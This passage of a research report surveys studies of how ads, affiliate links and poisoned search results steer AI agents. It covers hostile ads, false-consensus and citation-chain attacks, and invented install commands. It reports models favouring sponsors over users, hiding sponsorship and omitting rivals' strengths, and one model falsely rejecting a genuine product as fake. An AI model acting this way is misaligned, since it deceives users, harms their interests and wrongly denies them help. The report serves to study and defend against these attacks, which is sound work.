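The researchers also tested whether the ads depended on the agent's query. They sent each of about 170 tools four queries, combining two topics with two kinds of intent, such as a plain topic and a request to buy the same thing online. They repeated the set five times at 15-minute intervals. They measured the similarity of two replies by dividing the number of ads they shared by the total number of distinct ads in the two. For example, a reply with ads A, B and C and another with B, C and D share two of four ads, so their similarity is 0.5.

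Repeating the same query gave an average ad similarity of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered it by 0.42, and changing only the intent lowered it by 0.40. Tools differed widely. Changing the topic made no difference for 45% of them, while 29% replaced nearly all of their ads.

This doesn't necessarily mean advertisers were targeting particular queries. If an operator adds affiliate links to every product, searches for shoes and cameras will return different ads because they return different products. The result still matters for anyone who checks a tool before using it, because a harmful ad might appear only when an agent asks about installing Quillpack. A tester who asked about something else would see an ordinary reply.

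### Labels

Pouryousef and colleagues checked 6,499 ads for five pieces of information, which they drew from US and EU rules on advertising.

| Information about the ad | Share of ads that had it |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship, such as a commission | 28.7% |
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Clear separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| The reason for showing this ad | 5.5% |

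No ad had all five, and 42.2% had none. The legal rules are written for a person who sees the ad and its label together. In a tool result, the label is just more text, and the model may leave it out of the answer. If the tool result has no label, the model would have to infer from the link or the operator's description that someone stood to profit.

Ads that used separate data fields included an average of 3.0 of the five items, against 1.2 for ads with a marker in the text. The researchers propose standard ad fields for MCP, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model wrote. Each tool labeled ads the same way whether the agent's query was general or about buying something. The 9.3% is a share of ads, not servers, so a few servers that returned many unlabeled links could have lowered it considerably.

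### Links that hide where they lead

In 64.9% of the ads, the link did not reveal its destination. In 41.0% of all ads, the link used a redirect on the operator's own web address, and in 23.9% it went through an affiliate network. Such redirects are normal in affiliate marketing because they record who should earn the commission, so a hidden destination isn't in itself a sign of fraud.

Redirect links deprive an agent of one of its best checks, which is seeing where a link leads before following it. Suppose a software directory returns a result called "Quillpack installer", and the link is the directory's own address plus a short code. The agent can't tell from the link whether it leads to Quillpack's real website, a reseller or a lookalike site. Software that limits the agent to approved domains would not help much either. If the directory is on the approved list and the software checks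 only the first address, it allows every site the directory redirects to.

Opening the link may not show an agent where it leads. A person can check the address bar after the page loads, but some agents may receive only the text of the final page. If the agent puts the link into an install command, the computer may follow the redirect, download a file and run it before anyone sees where the file came from. The destination can also change after someone tests the link, as with the redirects behind search ads.

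Pouryousef and colleagues did not open any of the ad links, because a visit could count as a paid click. They therefore measured only the advertising and do not estimate how many of the links led to harmful pages.

EasyList, a list that many ad blockers use, matched only 4.5% of the ad links. Nearly half of the ad links started on the operator's own domain, and blocking everything from that domain would also remove the tool's ordinary results.

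## How AI agents respond to ads and sponsored labels

An ad that reaches an agent through a web page or a tool does no harm unless the agent acts on it. Researchers have tested how agents respond to ads mostly on mock shops and travel sites, where the agent chose between legitimate products, so their figures don't directly measure the risk from a fake install page. In these experiments, agents were slightly less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored". Placement at the top of the page, wording that matched the task, or an instruction from the assistant's operator often affected the agent's choice much more than the label did.

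### Ads on a hotel site and a newspaper site

Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, built a mock German-language hotel-booking site with a banner ad for one hotel and sponsored hotels among the ordinary listings. They gave each of four agents ten requests, mostly for a romantic holiday, and repeated each request ten times. Three agents used Browser Use, an open-source program that passes a page's code to a language model and carries out the clicks the model selects. The fourth was OpenAI's Operator, which works mainly from screenshots.

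The researchers then replaced the text banner with one that had its wording in an image, and repeated the requests with the three Browser Use agents. The table shows clicks per 100 runs.

| Agent | Text banner: banner clicks | Text banner: sponsored-listing clicks | Image banner: banner clicks | Image banner: sponsored-listing clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
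| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Operator | 47 | 20 | – | – |

With the text banner, most completed bookings went through an ad: 65 of 84 for GPT-4o, 51 of 70 for Claude and 32 of 43 for Gemini. The ads did not necessarily cause all of these bookings. The hotel in the banner also appeared in the ordinary listings, so an agent might have picked it anyway, and the site had no version without ads for comparison. Claude probably would have picked it anyway, because when the banner became an image, Claude clicked it less than half as often but chose the same hotel from the listings another 24 times. GPT-4o largely switched to a different hotel with a sponsored listing, so the ad's format did change its choice.

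The agents usually followed a clear request from the user rather than the ad. When the user asked for something cheap, they chose a hotel at €139 a night in at least 90% of runs, although the banner advertised another hotel at €202.

Agents could also read text inside an image. For two requests about Valentine's Day, Stöckl and Nitu added the holiday's name to the picture in a sponsored hotel listing. Claude's bookings of that hotel rose from none to 8 in 20 runs, and Operator's from none to 12.

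Claude also repeated some of the advertising in its advice to the user. Stöckl and Nitu tracked ten phrases and details from the text banner, such as the discount and the champagne reception, and Claude's final answers included 36% of them on average. Someone who read only the answer would not know that they came from an advertiser.

The follow-up, *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025), tested the same agents on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website, with tasks such as taking out a subscription, finding discount codes or summarising the sports news. The agents ignored the image banners at the side of the page, even when the image included a drawing of a button. When the researchers put a real button over the banner in the page's code, Claude and GPT-4o each clicked it in 7 of 10 runs and Gemini in 5. A text description in the code that didn't appear on the screen got even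 more clicks, 9 or 10 in 10 runs. Operator clicked none of the side banners.

Agents that read a page's code show the strongest preference for machine-readable text, so a person watching such an agent might not see the words that led it to click.

The newspaper experiment also tested whether an ad would lead an agent to spend money. In one task, the researchers asked the agent to find a competition and sign up for it, and included made-up card details in the request. The only competition on the site was part of a promotion for paid subscriptions. GPT-4o and Claude bought a subscription in all 10 runs, and Gemini in 7. None of them bought one when a subscription would only have made an article easier to read. The agents seem to have treated the purchase as a step in the user's task. An agent asked to install Quillpack would see an install command on a lookalike site the same way.

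More obvious pressure did not work on the agents. The researchers made a cookie notice with urgent warnings and a claim that 97.3% of users had agreed, and the agents never accepted it in 30 runs. In 28 of 30 runs, however, they accepted an ordinary notice that blocked the page.

### The penalty for a sponsored label

The hotel study didn't separate the effect of a label from the effect of an ad's position or content. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) did, using a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows on each page. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, which included "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", the shop's recommendation. Each model made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices. Because the badges were assigned at random, a difference in how often the agent chose products with a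 badge must be due to the badge and not to the products' quality.

They fitted a statistical model that gives each feature a coefficient, β. If an agent chooses a product with probability p, adding the feature changes that to

p′ = p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β)

The sponsored badge had a coefficient of −0.135 for Claude Sonnet 4, so adding it to a product the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time lowers that rate to 8.9%. The table gives the same calculation for the other badges and models. The figures for moving up a row are calculated from the published coefficients.

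| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from the second row to the first | 27% | 24% | 14% |

All three models were less likely to choose sponsored products, but only by one or two percentage points. The shop's endorsement at least doubled a product's chances of being chosen with every model and quadrupled them with Gemini.

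These effects don't depend on the look of the page. Allouah and colleagues repeated the test with a plain ranked list of product data, similar to what a search API or shopping tool returns. The agents still penalised the sponsored label, rewarded the endorsement and favoured certain positions near the top. Telling them to ignore position did little to change this. Also telling them to put price first weakened the endorsement's influence, but some of the position effect remained.

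The models in the table are from 2025, but the effects seem to go in the same direction for newer models. On a later poster, the same team (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues) name Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, and again report that a sponsored tag lowers a product's chances of being chosen, while promotion by the platform raises them significantly. They don't give the size of either effect on the poster.

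The influence of position may be shrinking. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected an agent's choice mainly when the model was set to reason less. With more reasoning, products in the middle of the list lost less of their share. They suggest that when an agent does the searching, a product's displayed attributes may matter more than its place on the page. An assistant's vulnerability to paid placement could therefore depend on a reasoning setting that the user may never see.

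### Models told to favour a sponsor

In Allouah and colleagues' shop, the agent worked only for the buyer. A company that operates an assistant can also instruct the model to favour whoever pays commission. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but didn't require it to. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random for each trial so that a model's opinion of a particular brand wouldn't distort the results.

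In the first experiment, the assistant could recommend a cheaper flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor.

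Wu and colleagues then tested whether a higher commission bought more recommendations. They varied the commission between 1% and 20% of the fare and the user's wealth between $400 and $200,000, and fitted this formula to each model's choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γ·r·c₁)

Here c₀ is the price of the cheaper flight, c₁ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. A large α means a model tends to recommend the sponsor regardless of the circumstances, while β and γ measure how much it responds to the user's cost and the company's gain. Most models had a moderate or high α and responded to the user's cost. They responded less consistently to the commission, partly perhaps because some already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could make little difference. On this evidence,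 a sponsor benefits considerably from being on the operator's list, though outbidding the other sponsors may add little.

Most models recommended the sponsor less often when the researchers told them to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case, frequently at rates above 90%.

In the second experiment, which bears more directly on disclosure, the user asked to book with a specific non-sponsoring airline, and the assistant could mention a sponsored alternative. GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user and the amount of reasoning, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The figure was 81% to 99% for GPT-5.1 and 95%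 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for.

A language model judged these answers, so some classifications may be wrong. But the gap between the information the assistant had and the information it gave the user is too wide for such errors to explain. Similarly, a correct label on a search or tool result may never reach the person making the decision.

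In a further test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender 71% of the time when the lender's loans were relevant to the user's question. Malware is a different kind of harm, and a model may well be more alert to it, but the result shows that a model can pass on a sponsor's harmful offer without being deceived about what it is.

An attacker can't normally write an assistant's system prompt, so these percentages apply to operators and their commercial partners. An attacker would have to become one of those partners, for example by offering commission through an affiliate programme that checks its members poorly.

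Users have at least one simple defence against a mild commercial instruction, which is to ask for a table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test with ten openly available models and with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the only two of the original 23 that they could still reach. A request for a table, about thirty tokens long (roughly twenty words), defeated the sponsored recommendation in all twelve. Putting the two prices side by side presumably makes it hard to recommend the more expensive flight. A table would help less against a lookalike site, which can copy every entry that the table compares.

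People seem to follow assistants that promote products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) summarises experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. Substantially more people picked randomly chosen e-books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books had ordinary placement in search results.

### Hostile ads aimed at web agents

The advertisers in these studies were selling real products, whereas *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ads designed to mislead an agent into clicking. The attacker had roughly the powers of an ordinary advertiser. The ad could contain text, images and a link but no program code, and the attacker knew nothing about the agent or the user's request. The ad's text presented clicking as necessary to continue the task.

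The researchers inserted the ad into web pages while agents worked through two standard sets of tasks, VisualWebArena and OSWorld. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked. The results varied widely by model:

| Model | Click rate on VisualWebArena | Click rate on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73–94% | 78–96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38–67% | 36–67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31–67% | 41–84% |
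| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | – | 22–24% |

Wang and colleagues write that the success rate exceeded 60% in most scenarios. In their main tests, it did so in 17 of the 30 combinations of model, task set and way of reading the page, 10 of them with GPT-4o. Each model's rate varied partly with how the agent received the page. On VisualWebArena, for instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked far more often when it had a screenshot as well as the page's text.

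Whether the agents clicked depended mostly on the ad's wording. An ordinary coffee ad in the same place and an ad that ordered the agent to abandon its instructions got no clicks from GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A false virus warning got clicks from GPT-4o in 21% of tasks and from Claude in 1%. The agents could ignore advertising and crude commands, much as they had rejected the alarming cookie notice on the newspaper site, but failed to do so when the ad appeared to be an obstacle in the task.

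Larger ads also drew more clicks. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o clicked 94% of the time when the ad covered about 8% of the screen and 38% when it covered 4%. A warning to avoid ads left the click rate above 90%. A warning that described the exact trick, which defenders wouldn't normally know in advance, reduced the rate to 57% when placed next to the user's request, but only to 89% when placed in the system prompt.

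The agents often went on to complete their original task. Given the page's text and a screenshot, GPT-4o finished 46% of its tasks with the hostile ad present and 45% without it. A user who checked only the result would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had visited an attacker's page.

These experiments didn't test a complete attack. The ads came from a mock ad server, so no advertising network could reject them, and the tests ended when the agent clicked an ad. The researchers assume that an attacker who controls the next page can easily mislead the agent further, but they didn't test whether the agent would download a program, reveal a password or run a command.

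GPT-4o and both Claude models are also old. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and later models have had much more training for work in a browser. The high click rates show that an ordinary ad slot was enough to divert agents of that period, but they are not an estimate for current agents, which could do much better or be vulnerable to different wording. A fair replication would need new ads written for current models, because an attacker would also write new ones.

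### Why agents discount the label but follow the ad

Allouah and colleagues measured the effect of a sponsored label on a product whose position stays the same, but advertisers usually pay for a better position and get the label with it. Combining the coefficients for position and label gives an estimate of the total effect. If the seller of a second-row product with a 10% chance of being chosen bought a labeled place in the first row, that chance would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This assumes that the label reduces a product's odds by the same proportion in either row. The label cancels only a small part of the gain from the better position with the first two models, but most of it with Gemini, whose choices depend less on the row.

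An agent also has to compare several options before a label can count against one of them. On the newspaper site, the agents tended to stop at the first offer that seemed good enough. When identical ads with working buttons appeared on both sides of the page, every click on a side banner went to the one on the left. An agent that behaves like this may take a labeled result at the top of a page because it never considers the genuine one below.

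Clicking a hostile ad did not involve choosing between products, so an agent's tendency to rate sponsored products lower did not apply. Training a model to prefer unsponsored products would probably not have protected it.

### What an attacker gains without a label

Removing only the sponsored label would give an attacker a fairly small benefit. Based on Allouah and colleagues' figures, the odds that an agent chose the product would rise by about 14% with Claude Sonnet 4, 28% with GPT-4.1 and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But an agent that refuses every labeled ad could choose the product only if the label were removed.

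Text that looks like independent praise produces the larger gain. The "Overall Pick" badge multiplied a product's odds by 2.9 with Claude, 2.2 with GPT-4.1 and 6.7 with Gemini. The shop awarded that badge, and sellers couldn't forge it, but anyone can write any claim on their own web page. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that fake cues of this kind work on language models. In its tests, persuasive phrases added to the descriptions of slightly worse options in shopping, recruitment and academic tasks sometimes led even highly capable models to pass over the best option.

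Honest-looking changes to a product's description can also make shopping agents more likely to buy it. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the individual tests showed no significant change, but one mousepad gained 22 points with GPT-4.1. A seller, or the owner of a lookalike site, can try many versions and keep the one that works.

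An attacker who wants to reach Quillpack's users through an agent therefore has reason to choose a sponsored article, an affiliate link or an ad in a tool result over a conventional search ad, which may carry a label that makes the agent less likely to choose it. Few of the tool ads that Pouryousef and colleagues checked were marked as sponsored. A conventional ad still makes sense if it appears in the top position and the agent reads little else.

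Commercial influence can steer a user without changing the list of products. In Li's example, one pair of headphones is more comfortable, another is better on a different feature, and both have the same battery life. A shopping assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. If the user answers "comfort", the assistant recommends the first pair, even if the user cares most about the feature that the question left out.

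Li tested this with simulated shoppers and a recent OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol. The model asked each shopper one question, and then a separate recommender, which didn't know who the sponsor was, chose a product. When the question was neutral, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). Telling gpt-6-sol that the platform would profit from one product, while also telling it to stay helpful, didn't change that share. This doesn't show that newer models resist the instructions Wu and colleagues used, because the models in Wu and colleagues' study made the recommendations themselves. When Li instructed gpt-6-sol to leave out the rival product's main strength, the sponsor's share rose to 70%.

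A simple statistical recommender was misled to the same extent, so the fault lay in the information it received. Another language model then reviewed 20 of the manipulated conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. It detected the problem only when it assessed whether the question had covered the real difference between the products.

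## How often manipulated search results change an assistant's advice

In the shop and flight experiments, the agent chose only among real products. Other researchers have put false pages among an agent's search results and counted how often the agent repeated the pages' claims to the user. The rate ranged from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model and the question. One model rejected nearly every invented VPN or food supplement but gave out the install command for an invented add-on every time.

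These tests begin after the attacker has obtained a place in the results, so they apply to bought and unbought places alike.

### The SearchGEO experiment

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in an experiment called SearchGEO. The experiment assumes that an honest user asks an ordinary question and that an attacker's pages already appear in the results for that question and for likely follow-up searches. The attacker can't change the search engine's ranking, publish on trusted sites such as Wikipedia or .gov domains, or see the assistant's instructions. Some real attackers can do more, like the scammers who planted phone numbers on government and university websites.

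The 44 questions covered health, finance, law and consumer technology, and most called for a recommendation, such as which password manager to use. For each question, the researchers invented a brand for the false pages to promote. The agent searched saved copies of real Google results, up to ten per search, in which the researchers had replaced the first result or the first three with false pages. Its first search always returned the false pages, but later searches on other topics returned live Google results without them.

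The researchers tried five kinds of manipulation:

- Hidden text: the visible page is harmless, but its code contains a passage about the brand that text-extraction software may pick up.
- Misleading summary: the short description in the search results promotes the brand, but the page itself never mentions it.
- Forged authority: one page poses as a research institution or an expert.
- False consensus: three pages of different types, such as a review, a forum thread and a news article, recommend the brand without referring to each other.
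- Citation chain: one page poses as an authority, a review cites it, and a forum post cites both.

The hidden text had two versions, an order to the AI and a supposed research finding. That made six attacks on each question, or 264 per model. Each model also had 44 runs with only genuine results, for a total of 308 cases. A language model judged whether the final answer recommended the brand. A recommendation counted even if it came with advice to consult a professional. After the researchers corrected one mistaken label, no model had recommended an invented brand in the runs with only genuine results.

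The table gives the attack success rate in percent, first over all 264 attacks and then for the three kinds that worked best.

| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | False consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 29.5 |
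| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 40.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |

The first column understates what an attacker could achieve by picking the best method. Gemini 3 Flash's 31.4% is an average over six attacks, three of which rarely worked on any model. False consensus alone succeeded against that model in 73% of cases.

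Across all 13 models, a hidden order to the AI succeeded in 0.3% of cases. On Gemini 3 Flash, the order worked 2% of the time, but the same hidden text phrased as a research finding worked 18%. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to recognise instructions from strangers, but a false finding contains no instruction.

The misleading summary succeeded in 1.2% of cases. It is the closest of the five to a search ad that reaches the model as a headline and a line or two of text, so such an ad would probably change few models' advice by itself. The comparison isn't exact, because in the experiment the model often also had the page's text, which didn't mention the brand.

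Cheaper models tended to do worse than more expensive ones from the same developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 33 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, and DeepSeek V4 Flash failed about twice as often as V4 Pro. Someone on a free or cheap plan may therefore have weaker protection without knowing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may still be vulnerable, since a model with a true failure rate of 1% could still get through 264 attacks without a failure.

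The two most resistant models seem to have avoided the false pages in different ways. Claude Sonnet often noted that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on its training data. That works for password managers, since the training data will have covered the established ones, but it helps little with new products.

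Some attacks had an effect even when the assistant didn't recommend the brand. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved toward the attacker's claim. In 15% of the failed citation-chain attacks, the answer scored at least 0.3 higher than it had with genuine results. A neutral mention of the brand counts for about 0.25.

The models also overrated the credibility of their own misled answers. On the technology questions, they rated these answers 0.61 out of 1 on average, while an outside model given no information about the attack rated them 0.30. Asking an assistant to rate its own answer is therefore a weak check on that answer.

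### More sources helped, a higher position did not

Chen and colleagues varied the number and position of the false pages on Gemini 3 Flash, the most easily misled model. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page from the false-consensus set, 55% with two, and 77% with three. The citation chain showed the same pattern. Repeating one forged authority two or three times made almost no difference, so the model responded to apparent agreement between different sources rather than to repetition.

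Moving the three pages up or down the list made no statistically significant difference. False consensus succeeded in 77% of cases with the pages at the top, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. Each group had only about 44 cases, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of the steep decline lower down the list that advertisers expect with human readers.

The model received a page only if it was among the ten results, but a higher position within those ten didn't detectably make the page more convincing. The agent received all ten results together, whereas a person may stop at the first. An attacker with a fixed budget would do better to get three different-looking pages anywhere in the results than to outbid everyone for the first slot. A search ad supplies only one source, so an ad for a fake copy of Quillpack would gain from a sponsored article and a forum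 thread that named the same website.

Position mattered far more in the mock shop than in SearchGEO, but the shop agent was choosing among comparable products, while the SearchGEO agent had to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar brand. Position would also matter more if a search tool passed on only the first three results, or if the agent opened only one or two pages.

### When the advice is an install command

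In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked about skills for OpenClaw, where a bad recommendation is a command that installs software. They wrote ten requests for skills for high-stakes work, such as booking travel or handling payroll. They ran each request once with genuine search results and once with three false pages that all named the same invented skill.

| Result | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
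|---|---|---|
| False pages: gave the command for the invented skill | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine results: gave no useful answer | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Genuine results: rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Only 2 of the 264 attacks in the main experiment had succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini. The most likely explanation is that it had learned about the leading VPNs in training but not about any OpenClaw skills, so for the skills it had to rely on the search results. Any model has to do the same for software released after its training.

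A single false page was usually enough to make two GPT models accept an invented skill. Chen and colleagues tried hidden text, a planted page and a forged authority on four OpenClaw requests each. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in all 12 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted it in 11. They also tested 12 cases about skills for two other systems, Anthropic Skills and Hermes Agent, using three false pages that agreed with each other. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill in 11 of these cases and GPT-5.5 in 10. Claude Sonnet accepted none in any of these tests.

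The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, since a model with a true rate of only 70% could still succeed ten times out of ten. The researchers also chose the requests to examine how the failure happens, and no command ran. But the gap between the main experiment and this one is far too large to be due to chance.

Claude Sonnet's refusals included false rejections of OpenClaw. When Chen and colleagues rewrote four of the requests so that the skill would only read information, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight, the model no longer dismissed OpenClaw, but three of the four answers were still of no use. It made no false rejections in three questions about Hermes Agent or eight about ordinary developer tools. The false rejections therefore seem to occur when a request combines OpenClaw with a risky task.

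Some suspicion of OpenClaw skills was reasonable. *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, describes a campaign in February 2026 that spread infostealers through ClawHub, a public registry of skills. Researchers counted 1,184 malicious packages there, roughly a fifth of those listed. Warning users about that registry would have been good advice, but the malicious packages don't justify telling users that a genuine product is fake.

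A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate alone doesn't show whether the model helps people. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to install a skill, and attackers have placed false pages in the results for ten of them. A model that behaved like GPT-5.4-mini in this test would give all ten a harmful command. One that behaved like Claude Sonnet would refuse all 1,000 people, which would protect those ten but leave the other 990 without an answer. Bing's AI search sent a user to a fake OpenClaw installer, and a refusal would have protected that user. But people who get no help may search for themselves and click a sponsored result.

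*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that coding agents which run commands themselves also install software from untrusted package registries almost unconditionally, so attackers gain little by inventing a plausible package name. The same models could detect an attack when asked to look for one. A short security instruction, combined with an automatic check before installation, closed most of the gap between this ability and their default behavior.

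### Defence prompts and agent software

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a warning would help. They gave three of the more vulnerable models a prompt with a ranking of source types by reliability and instructions to check web addresses, treat all retrieved text as possibly hostile, and require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. Separately, they ran the same models inside OpenClaw with its standard settings. The table shows the success rate over all attacks, in percent.

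| Model | No defence | Defence prompt | Inside OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

The prompt helped every model but left considerable risk. On Gemini 3 Flash, it stopped the hidden text completely and reduced false consensus from 73% to 55%, but the citation chain still worked about two-thirds of the time. An attacker who publishes three pages can appear to satisfy a rule requiring three sources, because the model cannot easily detect that one person wrote them all.

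The effect of OpenClaw depended on the model. The success rate of forged authority rose from 27% to 59% with Gemini 3 Flash but fell from 23% to 11% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers didn't identify which part of OpenClaw caused this, so a company can't assume that a model's test result will hold when the model runs inside different software.

They also had to instruct the agents to search. Without that instruction, Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw searched in only 29% of cases, and MiniMax M2.7 in 0.3%. An assistant that answers from memory avoids false pages but misses anything that has changed since its training.

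### SafeSearch and a single bad page

In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how one unreliable page affected 17 models, most of them from 2025. A language model generated 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, misinformation, bias, harmful advice and hidden instructions. Each case had a harmless question and one false page, which the researchers added after five genuine Google results in the agent's first search. Without that page, the harmful outcome appeared in less than 1% of answers on average.

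GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate depended heavily on the software around it. With the simplest version, which searched once for the user's exact words, it failed in 90.5% of cases, the worst result in the study. The rate was 77.8% when the model could choose up to three searches itself, and 57.4% with a "deep research" program, which splits a question into several searches and then looks for gaps.

Raising GPT-4.1-mini's search limit from three to nine lowered its failure rate only when it had to use every search. When it could stop early, the rate stayed at about 74%, because it usually did. When it had to use every search, the rate was 50% with three searches and 37% with nine.

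*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 34 studies, reports that agents often dilute the effect of a single false page by searching further, but that an attacker who can add a page to every search is much more successful. The survey groups ad slots with other ways to insert an entry directly into the results. An advertiser who bids on many related phrases might come close to appearing in every search, provided that the search provider passes ads on to the assistant.

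In the advertising cases, the page promoted a product, and the attack succeeded if the assistant recommended it regardless of its quality. The average success rate was 65.3% with a single search and 42.2% with deep research, which was tested on only five of the models. Results varied widely between models even with the same software. With a single search, GPT-4.1-mini followed the promotion 92.8% of the time, GPT-5 13.9% and GPT-5-mini 10.0%. The page appeared as an ordinary search result, so these figures measure responses to undisclosed promotion, not to labeled ads.

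These failure rates are also higher than a random set of cases would give. Dong and colleagues kept a case only if its page had misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. In advertising, 60 of 192 cases passed both this test and a check that the harm didn't occur without the page. The choice of cases can greatly change the result. In a separate set of advertising cases, GPT-5-mini failed in 31% of those that had misled it at its lowest reasoning setting, but in only 6% of those that had misled Qwen3-8B and not GPT-5-mini.

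Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model that both studies tested. It failed in 11.0% of SafeSearch cases when it chose its own searches and in 12.5% of SearchGEO's attacks. These similar rates are weak evidence because the cases are so different, but they suggest that SafeSearch's very high averages are due in large part to the older and smaller models it tested.

The position of the false page made little difference here either. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 94.6% of cases when the page came first, 90.1% when it was in the middle and 90.5% when it came last. The failure rate was already so high that a better position could not raise it much.

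Dong and colleagues tried two defences. A reminder that some websites may be unreliable had little effect. Using GPT-4.1-mini to remove suspicious results beforehand roughly halved the attack's success rate, although it caught only 44% of the false pages. GPT-4.1-mini could often identify a bad page when that was its only task, even though it relied on the same kind of page when answering a question.

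GPT-5-mini may do better partly because it considers the credibility of sources as it reasons. The attack succeeded in 15% of cases where a summary of the model's reasoning discussed credibility and in 35% of cases where it didn't. This correlation doesn't show that considering credibility prevented the attack, because some false pages may be easier to notice.

The study also estimated how common poor pages are without an attack. GPT-4.1 wrote one plausible query for each of 1,000 imaginary users, and the researchers collected 8,933 Google results. GPT-4.1 classed 380 of them (4.3%), or about four for every ten queries, as probable content farms, which publish shallow articles in bulk to attract search traffic. Poor pages therefore regularly reach the top ten results without any special effort against AI assistants. The 4.3% doesn't measure the chance of meeting an attacker's page, because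 few content farms are likely to be trying to install malware.

### Disguised web addresses

An agent could check a page's address before opening it, but a domain's owner can put almost any words before or after the domain name. In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) created 61,845 disguised addresses from known malicious websites and asked 12 models whether to accept such addresses during everyday tasks, such as tracking a package or ordering food.

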